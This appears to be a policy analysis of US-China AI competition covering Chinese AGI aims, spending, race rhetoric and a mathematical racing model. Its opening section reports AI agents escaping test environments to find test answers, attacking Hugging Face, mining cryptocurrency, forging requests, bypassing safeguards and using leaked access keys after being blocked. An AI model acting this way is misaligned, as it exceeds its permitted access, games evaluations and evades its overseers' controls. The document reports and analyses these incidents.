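The large incidents with AI agents that became public in 2026 came from the United States. If Chinese haste made accidents much more likely, some of the first serious incidents should have come from China. The first of the large American incidents was the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI models that had escaped from a closed test environment and were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI disclosed its models' part five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment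 Failures*.

Other companies soon made similar disclosures. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta along with OpenAI. By August, a public tally reported in StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare* counted seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta.

OpenAI's accident had ordinary causes. The National Interest (2026) points out that people at the company relaxed the models' safety limits for the test, designed the faulty enclosure and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. Anyone reviewing those decisions could have stopped them. OpenAI made these mistakes despite a free press, a sceptical public and many outside critics. This weakens Drexel's case for spreading American AI as a safety measure, which depended on American developers being more careful.

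The incidents are weaker evidence against the 2023 article, because Drexel and Kelley wrote that the United States faced a high risk of costly failures as the developer of the newest capabilities. None of the incidents was a catastrophe on CNAS's scale, so the prediction about catastrophes remains untested.

The known Chinese incidents are much smaller. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that Reuters examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. Reuters found that Chinese models had behaved deceptively in tests, much as American ones had, but found no evidence of an agent escaping to the wider internet. The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said it had connected to an outside computer without instructions and used company machines to mine cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it.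 DeepSeek disclosed in September that agents in training had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards.

In October, Tencent apparently became the first of China's biggest technology companies to acknowledge rogue agents, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Swarmchasers, an outside research group, recorded 2,818 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out which entrances people use at parks, museums and zoos. When Amap blocked them, they tried other methods, including using access keys they found in public code. Most attempts failed. Tencent said the agents came from its evaluations of other companies' models.

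Chinese developers might have had fewer serious incidents because their models are less capable. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that they might have to advance further before they encountered such incidents. If he is right, the American incidents are a result of more advanced models, and Chinese developers will have similar ones as their own models improve. They might also have had fewer incidents because they were more careful or ran fewer risky tests.

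Chinese companies might instead have kept quiet about their accidents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese incidents "might not be publicly reported". Even a fairly high rate of accidents could go unnoticed. If Chinese companies had 15 incidents, as many as in the August tally of American ones, and each had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be about a one in five chance that the public heard of none. Researchers also pay much less attention to Chinese developers. Remler complains that the most rigorous research has focused almost entirely on American ones.

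Accidents that harm foreign companies are harder to hide, though. Hugging Face detected the July attack and announced it before OpenAI came forward. If a Chinese agent had done comparable damage to an American or European company, the victim would have had good reason to disclose it, and Chinese censors couldn't have prevented that. The lack of any such report is modest evidence that no Chinese agent has yet caused a large, visible accident abroad, but it is almost no evidence about accidents inside Chinese companies or at Chinese victims.

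The response to the American incidents fits Drexel and Kelley's argument better. Employees and executives, including Amodei, publicly demanded a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies have faced less public scrutiny and no such pressure from their own staff. Beijing can still learn from American failures, which its censors have little reason to hide. On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, said, without naming any country, that escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks".

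American openness was also partly a matter of luck. In Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, Hugging Face head Clement Delangue says he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company hadn't disclosed the attack. Thorbecke finds it remarkable that loosely organised hobbyists, rather than the companies, uncover so much of this behaviour. They also uncovered the Tencent case, in which the company running the agents and the company affected were both Chinese. Tencent confirmed the activity two days after the researchers published their findings, and Alibaba declined to comment.

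## The view that Beijing wants useful AI rather than superintelligence

Some analysts think China's leaders mostly want AI for modest, practical tasks, such as finding the gates of a zoo, the task of the agents on Tencent's cloud. Some in Washington compare the same technology to the atomic bomb. If the analysts are right, Beijing isn't racing to build superintelligence, and the Americans who feel they must build it first are competing with a country that has different goals.

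Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has made this case most fully. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries and services. If he is right, Beijing has less reason to push its companies towards AI that improves itself, which is where many researchers most fear a loss of control, and the United States has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

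*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) gives three reasons why the two capitals think differently. First, Chinese officials are less sure that today's methods lead to AGI, and their documents set dates for spreading AI but none for a sudden leap in its abilities. Second, they don't assume that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once somebody has proved it works. Third, officials put AI in the same class as electricity or the internet, which, as Chan puts it, nobody "won". AI Plus closely resembles Internet Plus, a programme from 2015.

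### What Beijing wants AI for

China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and the country has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has residents, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). People or machines will have to do the work of those who retire. The government plans to try out robots in industries that are short of workers, according to *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. It also hopes that patients in poor rural areas could one day consult digital versions of specialists from the big cities.

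China's workforce is ageing, but about 19 per cent of young people who want a job can't find one, roughly twice the American rate. A program that does the work of a retiring accountant may also do the work of the graduate who hoped to replace her. Beijing's own documents suggest that it worries about white-collar job losses, though VandeHei writes that they don't concern it much. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found that concern about employment recurs throughout the plan, which promises retraining and help for people who lose their jobs.

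The other motive is to reduce dependence on foreign technology, above all American chips. Xi Jinping wants AI to be the "lead goose" that pulls the rest of the economy along, and he doesn't want Washington to be able to hold back its development.

Beijing's own account emphasises practical use. In November 2026, when investors had begun to talk of a bubble, the state news agency Xinhua published *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026), which argues that an industry should be judged by the needs it meets, not by shareholder returns. It reports that more than 30 per cent of large industrial companies have adopted AI, and cites an International Labour Organization study that found efficiency gains of 30 to 100 per cent in the core work of Chinese firms. The government wants AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan, about $1.5 trillion, by the end of 2030. These numbers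 come from an article written to reassure, and the adoption figure could include firms that use a chatbot in only one office.

Prominent people in China are more doubtful. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the cyberspace regulator, as saying that large models are overhyped and still some way from being real tools of production. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, sees a repeat of the Solow paradox, Robert Solow's observation in the 1980s that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Tencent's own research institute has argued that much of the growth linked to AI comes from spending on AI itself. These doubts are consistent with Chan's view, since Beijing may want useful AI and get less of it than it hopes.

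### Efficiency, adoption and physical integration

Chan thinks Chinese developers are competing in three areas other than the race to AGI. One is efficiency, which means getting more performance from fewer chips and less memory, and they have made substantial progress on several techniques.

- In a *mixture of experts*, the developer divides a model's parameters into groups and runs only a few of the groups for each word. A model with a trillion parameters that runs 40 billion at a time needs about as much calculation per word as an ordinary model of 40 billion.
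- *Sparse attention* cuts the cost of long texts. An ordinary model compares each word with every earlier word, which comes to about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 words. If the model picks out 2,000 earlier words for each new one, it makes about 200 million, a saving of 96 per cent.
- *Quantisation* stores each parameter less precisely. A trillion parameters take up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 500 at four bits. Some research has found that very low precision makes models worse.

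DeepSeek uses sparse attention, which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* credits with helping the company's V3.2 model nearly match OpenAI's GPT-5 on hard reasoning tasks, probably with far less computing power. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, trained one of its reasoning models to run at four-bit precision from the start. Chan thinks distillation from American models explains only part of this progress.

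The second direction is adoption. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, though American companies still earn much more from their models.

The third direction, physical integration, means putting AI into machines. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Unitree, a robot maker, said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying humanoids on their assembly lines. Some local governments have opened laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has launched a phone with an assistant that can order food or book tickets by operating other apps, though such phones have had trouble accessing WeChat, China's main messaging app. The best self-driving systems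 and robot software are still American, but China has the advantage that its electric car, battery and sensor factories can also make parts for robots.

Chan says that necessity and policy both pushed companies towards efficiency. This is hard to interpret, because a company that wanted AGI and couldn't get enough chips would also work on efficiency, and could use whatever it saved to train a bigger model. Physical integration and domestic adoption are better evidence for Chan's view, since they take money and engineers that a company set on AGI alone would probably use elsewhere.

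Useful AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent. If 500 million people each let an agent on their phone make one payment a day, and a bad update causes one wrong payment in every 100,000, the agents will make 5,000 wrong payments a day. Ordinary faults like this can do more harm as a government deploys agents more widely.

### One Chinese term with two meanings

Much of the argument about Beijing's aims concerns the meaning of the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* means "general" or "all-purpose", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". The English term "artificial general intelligence" puts "general" right next to "intelligence", which suggests a mind like a person's. In Chinese, "general" comes before the whole term "artificial intelligence", so the phrase can just as well mean AI with many uses, as opposed to AI that only recognises faces. An official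 who took it to mean a humanlike mind would prepare for machines that could replace scientists, while one who took it to mean AI with many uses might order a better chatbot.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) appears once in the 2017 national AI plan, in a passing line about mathematical models. It became important in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had not used the term before. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to build AGI.

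A couple of months after the meeting, the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained what the term meant, which is how the Party usually clarifies a big announcement. The article distinguishes specialised AI, which uses one set of algorithms for one task, from general AI, which can take in text, images and speech together and apply what it has learned to new problems. ChinaTalk's sceptic concludes that the leaders meant systems that can do several tasks, and notes that the article described such AI as still in its "early stages".

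That is a fair reading of the examples, which would fit a good chatbot today. But the article, in the passage that Chan translates, says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and that it draws inferences as a person does. Researchers have long used "strong AI" for machines that match the human mind. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, used the term in the same newspaper in February 2025, when he wrote that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI and called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The 2023 texts therefore show that the leaders wanted AI with broad abilities. The texts give no date for it and no sign that anyone was thinking about AI far beyond human level.

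Later government actions support the modest reading. The industry ministry included "AGI" in a round of research funding, along with the metaverse and brain implants. The AGI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size. Beijing's city government used the phrase in a 2023 policy that Chan could hardly tell apart from ordinary support for AI.

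### The AI Plus targets and the Five-Year Plan

The numbers foreigners quote most often come from the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the main document on AI Plus. It sets a target "penetration rate" for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Elsewhere, the document gives internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables as examples of such devices. VandeHei describes the 2030 target more broadly than the document does, as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy.

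The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the document doesn't explain how penetration will be measured. If officials count the share of new phones that come with an AI assistant, manufacturers could meet the target with their next models, but if they count the share of office work that agents do, reaching 90 per cent by 2030 would transform the economy. Local officials who want to report success will presumably prefer the first method.

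AI Plus covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. None of these requires AGI, and the document doesn't mention it as a goal. But some of the supporting clauses would suit a more ambitious programme. The State Council asks for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, new model architectures, and research into the "uncharted territories" of AI.

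The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature published in March 2026, is more explicit. AI Safety in China translates the key phrase as "exploring pathways towards AGI development". EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has "exploring pathways towards general AI", so the two teams of translators resolved the ambiguity differently. The phrase comes at the end of a sentence about AI agents, robots and swarms, in one of the plan's 62 chapters. According to AI Safety in China, "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date nor confidence in any single route. The plan is nevertheless the first major national document to use the term since 2023.

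A second passage has attracted less notice. The plan's list of brain science projects includes the goal to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The verb is "build" rather than "explore", but the entry is half a sentence among projects on brain disease and neural implants.

Overall, the new plan focuses more on practical use than its predecessor, which treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. It has a whole chapter on applying AI and related technologies in industry, daily life and government. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers are doing so well.

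In the plan's strongest language, the government promises "extraordinary measures" (Chan's translation) or "unconventional measures" (EUCLERA's) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, where the promises are milder, so the phrase does not announce a crash programme in AI.

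This supports Chan, but only up to a point. He calls China's effort to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like", and a country that wanted AGI by the late 2030s and expected no help from American suppliers would have to start with chips. But it would also need chips for its cars, phones and missiles, so the effort is consistent with either aim.

### Spending in China and the United States

A government's budget can show its priorities even when its plans are vague. The spending figures for China are incomplete and cover different things, so the table gives yearly averages next to American amounts.

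| Spending | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-guided funds, invested in Chinese AI firms | $184 billion | 2000–2023 | $8 billion |
| Bank of China programme for the AI industry | $140 billion | Five years from 2025 | $28 billion |
| Alibaba, planned spending on AI and cloud computing | $53 billion | Three years from 2025 | $18 billion |
| Microsoft, AI data centres and equipment | $80 billion | 2025 | $80 billion |
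| All private funding for AI in the United States | $285 billion | 2025 | $285 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned | $650 billion | 2026 | $650 billion |

Enikos' *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* takes its totals for the state-guided funds and for American private funding from a New York Times report. Investors put more into American AI in 2025 than China's state-guided funds put into AI firms in 24 years. The Bank of China programme and Alibaba's plan together average about $46 billion a year, a little over half of what Microsoft spent in 2025.

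Even this comparison may overstate China's spending. The Bank of China, a big state-owned bank, is offering loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investment, and borrowers must repay the loans. The money can also go to robots, drones, new materials or biomanufacturing. But the table leaves out ByteDance and other large spenders, and the Times reports that the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars in new finance during 2025. A full Chinese total for that year would be well above $46 billion, though it would have to be several times that figure to match the American total.

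How the state divides its money among technologies is better evidence of its aims than how much it spends in total. The third round of its main chip fund is worth $47 billion, while the AI start-up fund that RAND describes has $8.2 billion. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund has robots and other AI in physical machines among its chief targets. This is the spending we would expect from a government that wanted self-reliance and better factories.

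The reason nobody in China has invested in AI on the American scale is less clear. ChinaTalk's believer blames export controls, arguing that Chinese companies would build the same huge clusters if they had enough chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small data centres that often stood half idle. He thinks China lacked an investor who believed in AGI. ChinaTalk judges the sceptic's case stronger, especially about the government, but warns that its verdict applies to early 2025.

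### Every province wants an AI industry

Much of that scatter comes from local governments. Provinces have copied one another's AI projects since 2017, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 set off another rush. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, said the region "cannot be absent" from the field. Wang Yong, an economist at Peking University, found that some local governments saw investment in traditional industries as a sign of being behind the times.

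The likely result is too many data centres and too much debt. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that provinces had no need to duplicate each other's work, and that they could be left with overcapacity and bad loans. China has been through this with solar panels and electric cars. RAND adds that the state allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently, which matters more because China can't buy as many as it wants.

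At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi complained that officials always propose the same few things, namely AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing them. People's Daily then told local governments to play to their own strengths.

The provinces' duplication of each other's AI efforts is strong evidence against a concentrated national sprint to AGI, since a government in such a hurry wouldn't let Guangxi compete with Beijing for processors. But it doesn't show that the leaders are relaxed about AI, because the central government may find it hard to make the provinces stop. It tried earlier to concentrate research in a $300 million AI "megaproject", which according to ChinaTalk ended up funding dozens of small projects.

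### Companies that do want AGI

The heads of China's AI companies talk very differently from its officials. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation, which doesn't have the milder meaning that the Chinese term can have. Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after its mission to reach AGI, which he has called the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. The heads of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, two other leading start-ups, have said similar things.

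Alibaba matters most here because it has the most money. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has given a commercial reason for wanting AGI: wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In a speech in the autumn of 2025, he stated the goal of superintelligence as plainly as any American executive has, predicting that AI would pass human level, improve itself repeatedly and become superintelligent.

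Some of this is salesmanship, and some Chinese executives disagree. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, says today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. But the talk has become more specific since Chan wrote. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's Yao calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now expect human-level AI but don't yet think seriously about AI far above that level. Wu's speech is an obvious exception.

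Chan answers that companies aren't the government. The two are distinct, but less clearly than before. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports that Yao called for a "long-term AGI organisation" in China at an event that local authorities co-hosted and senior Beijing officials attended. A state-backed fund was leading DeepSeek's planned share sale in 2026. Officials who invest in a company that says it exists to build AGI may only want its cheap chatbots for their hospitals, but their money also funds its work on AGI.

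The state also runs AGI laboratories. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, who made his name at the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu dismisses much of the excitement over large language models and looks to the human brain for a better method. As his example shows, Chinese scepticism about chatbots does not necessarily mean a lack of interest in AGI.

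A more basic objection is that useful AI might lead to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes initiatives in that city that expose AI to real-world problems in order to move it towards general intelligence. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, explains a similar idea in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Developers would first build a "brain" that handles language and images, then give it hands and feet. The machine would act in the world, and the results of every attempt would go straight back into its training. On this theory, using robots in a car factory is also a form of AGI research. Nobody has shown that the method works. If it does, Chan's third direction leads to AGI, even though he says Beijing isn't heading there.

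The official tone has also shifted a little. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may express only the journal's view, and it didn't propose slowing down. Still, it treats AI as more than a useful technology like electricity, which makes it harder to argue that nobody near the leadership takes superintelligence seriously.

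### What a change of aim would look like

Beijing could in principle be pursuing AGI in secret. Chan doubts it, partly because Chinese officials and state institutes use the term in public and let company founders do the same. That is weak evidence, since a secret project wouldn't require silence from everyone outside it. He gives more weight to three things that a government racing to build AGI would do but Beijing wasn't doing in February 2026.

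When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would instead buy every advanced chip it could get. Limiting imports might make sense if Beijing expected AGI in 15 years, because by then a domestic chip industry would be worth more than a few hundred thousand foreign processors.

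If Beijing wanted superintelligence, it would also pool its chips in one national project. China is building a national computing network, but the official in charge describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, and Chan saw no sign of the state taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's. Pooling would make a big difference. Xinhua puts China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 × 10^21 operations per second. If engineers could combine a tenth of that and keep it 40 per cent busy, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 18 days. But the chips come from different makers, sit in different provinces and already have customers, so the state would have to move a lot of hardware and upset a lot of companies, which outsiders would probably notice.

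Finally, a government racing to AGI would keep its best models to itself. The evidence on this point has begun to change. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, heads of Chinese laboratories said that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their weights, but press reports at the time said Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Restrictions alone wouldn't prove a race to AGI, since a government might also want to keep hacking tools away from criminals or technology away from competitors.

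ChinaTalk would look for resources flowing to one place and, at the same time, leaders talking differently about the goal. The Qiushi article is a small change in how leaders talk. DeepSeek's share sale would put state money behind a single AGI company, but the $7.35 billion involved is only about 1 per cent of what the four American giants planned to spend in 2026. The Five-Year Plan orders feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters, and how the government used such a cluster would be a better test. Renting it by the hour to hospitals and carmakers would support Chan's account, while reserving all of it for one team and one model would give him reason to reconsider.

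## The view that the rivalry itself creates the risk

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and several co-authors argue that American companies and officials have used a supposed race with China to loosen regulation and win contracts. They warn that even if Beijing isn't racing to build superintelligence, it could start because Americans talk and act as though it already were. Each country would then take less care with AI for fear of losing to the other.

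Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of the US-China race story comes almost entirely from the West. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) largely agree, noting that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race and that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip sales. But they think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, and that a real race could end in an American defeat, a war or a loss of control over AI.

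### Who has used the claim, and for what

The fullest history of the claim is Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer and based on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Liu starts with China's 2017 plan, which alarmed American technology and defence circles. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

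Other companies used the claim against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California considered a bill to make developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but it had many other opponents, so it is hard to say how much the China argument contributed.

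Two defence contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, cited China when they asked for more military spending on AI. In the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI got one worth $249 million.

A company can profit from a true warning, so these interests don't refute the claim. The fact that companies use the same race to justify opposite policies is more telling. Anthropic wants to keep American chips out of China and says the United States must win, while Nvidia wants to sell chips there and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

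The claim has also affected how officials talk about safety. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the military to put AI into a range of systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended.) The remark, a very direct statement of what Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, appears in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Homeland Security News Wire's reprint of an essay by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in China use the same reasoning, and that this reasoning also reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

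### From chip controls to self-reliance and back

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Liu, it did so partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. Beijing put more money into its own chips. RAND describes how Chinese developers had to choose between improving their models quickly and making themselves less vulnerable to sanctions.

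On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Washington. President Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. R1 can hardly have caused the revocation, given the timing, but it quickly became an argument for it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". On 21 January Scale AI's chief executive took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

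That July the White House published an AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference at the time. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

Events up to this point fit the theory, but later ones fit it less well. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that the administration angered security experts in Washington by letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits. Beijing, which might have welcomed the sales, summoned Nvidia over an alleged security problem with the chips, which the company denied. UTS (2025), an Australian university, expected a ban on official purchases and a harder push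 for self-sufficiency. Beijing later limited imports of the more powerful H200 as well.

The American controls made self-reliance urgent, but Beijing would have wanted it anyway. The 2017 plan, which predates the controls, already listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses. If the controls had caused the push for self-reliance, relaxing them should also have weakened it, although a customer that has been cut off once might reasonably look for other suppliers even after sales resume.

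DeepSeek's turn to a state-backed fund is a better example of the feedback. The company turned to the fund because it was short of computing power, and American controls had worsened that shortage. A policy meant to keep AGI out of the Party-state's hands therefore seems to have brought one of the companies most intent on building AGI closer to the state.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which each American restriction gives China more reason to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that American pressure could lead to a conflict and wreck any global framework for AI safety. Both are forecasts. There is good evidence that Americans have dropped safety rules, citing the race, but very little that American rhetoric has made any Chinese developer less careful. The remark in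 Shanghai is about the strongest evidence of that effect.

### How a race turns a small lead into a large risk

The theory behind this view is older than the rivalry over chatbots. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. (They thank Ó hÉigeartaigh for helpful discussions.) It has four ingredients:

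- *Capability*, written *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. The gap between the best team and the second best is the lead, Δ.
- *Safety*, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works as intended if that team wins. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.
- A team's *score* is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
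- *Enmity*, *e*, is the cost of losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a fairly careful safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.1. The follower can beat that score by choosing a safety level just under 0.4. It then has nearly a 40 per cent chance of a success worth 1, or about 0.4 on average. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.3 on average, so it does better by cutting its precautions and overtaking the leader.

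The leader anticipates this and lowers its safety to 0.4. To overtake now, the follower would have to lower its safety below 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of slightly less than 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower gives up. The leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The model's main result when everyone knows everyone else's capability is therefore that the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

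| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real lead or enmity on this scale, but they show why both sides of the American debate can appeal to the model. Those who want to stay well ahead of China are trying to increase the lead, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors worry about enmity. Chip controls may affect both. If the controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. If they also convinced Beijing that an American victory would be as bad as a disaster, enmity would rise to 1 and the chance would be 60 per cent again. Beijing's view matters because the follower's fear of losing determines how careful the leader can be without being overtaken.

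More surprisingly, the model shows that disaster can be more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if every team knows them all. The risk rises because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. The United States and China are nearer to the case of full knowledge, since anyone can compare their published AI models. But hiding capabilities makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

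### Where the model fits the two countries badly

The race in the model has a finish line, but Graylin and Dan Wang doubt that the AI race has one. Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one reaches superintelligence. If he is right, coming second is less of a disadvantage than in the model, and laboratories have less reason to cut corners.

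The model also treats each competitor as a single team. In the United States, the leading company's closest rival is usually another American company, so its caution may depend on a lead of a few weeks over a competitor in San Francisco rather than several months over China. A longer national lead would do little to ease that domestic pressure. But Congress could require all American companies to take precautions at once, whereas the model includes no government that could do this.

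The model probably understates the danger of a race in one respect, because it allows only the winner to cause a disaster. In reality, a company in second or fifth place can cause one too, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had won the race.

Real developers also disagree about how dangerous their work is. Rendall and his co-authors mention the "unilateralist's curse", which means that if any one of several developers can go ahead, the least worried one decides for everybody. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare some officials' attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that thought this way would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which means an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and his co-authors leave out.

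### Would a secure lead make the leader careful?

Many supporters of competition accept that racing is dangerous but think it would happen anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own account supports this view. If the real race is between American companies, they would keep competing for customers, researchers and investors even if nobody in Washington mentioned China again. They would lose a good excuse for avoiding regulation but would still have their main reason to hurry. China's leaders set their 2030 goal in 2017, and according to Liu, American fears of losing a race began as a reaction to that goal.

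If competition is unavoidable, the safest course may be to get far enough ahead to have time for some caution, as Amodei wants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already called for a "healthy lead" in 2024 for the same reason, and expected Washington to use it to negotiate international safety rules. Armstrong's formula supports the case for a lead, because a larger lead allows more safety at any level of enmity.

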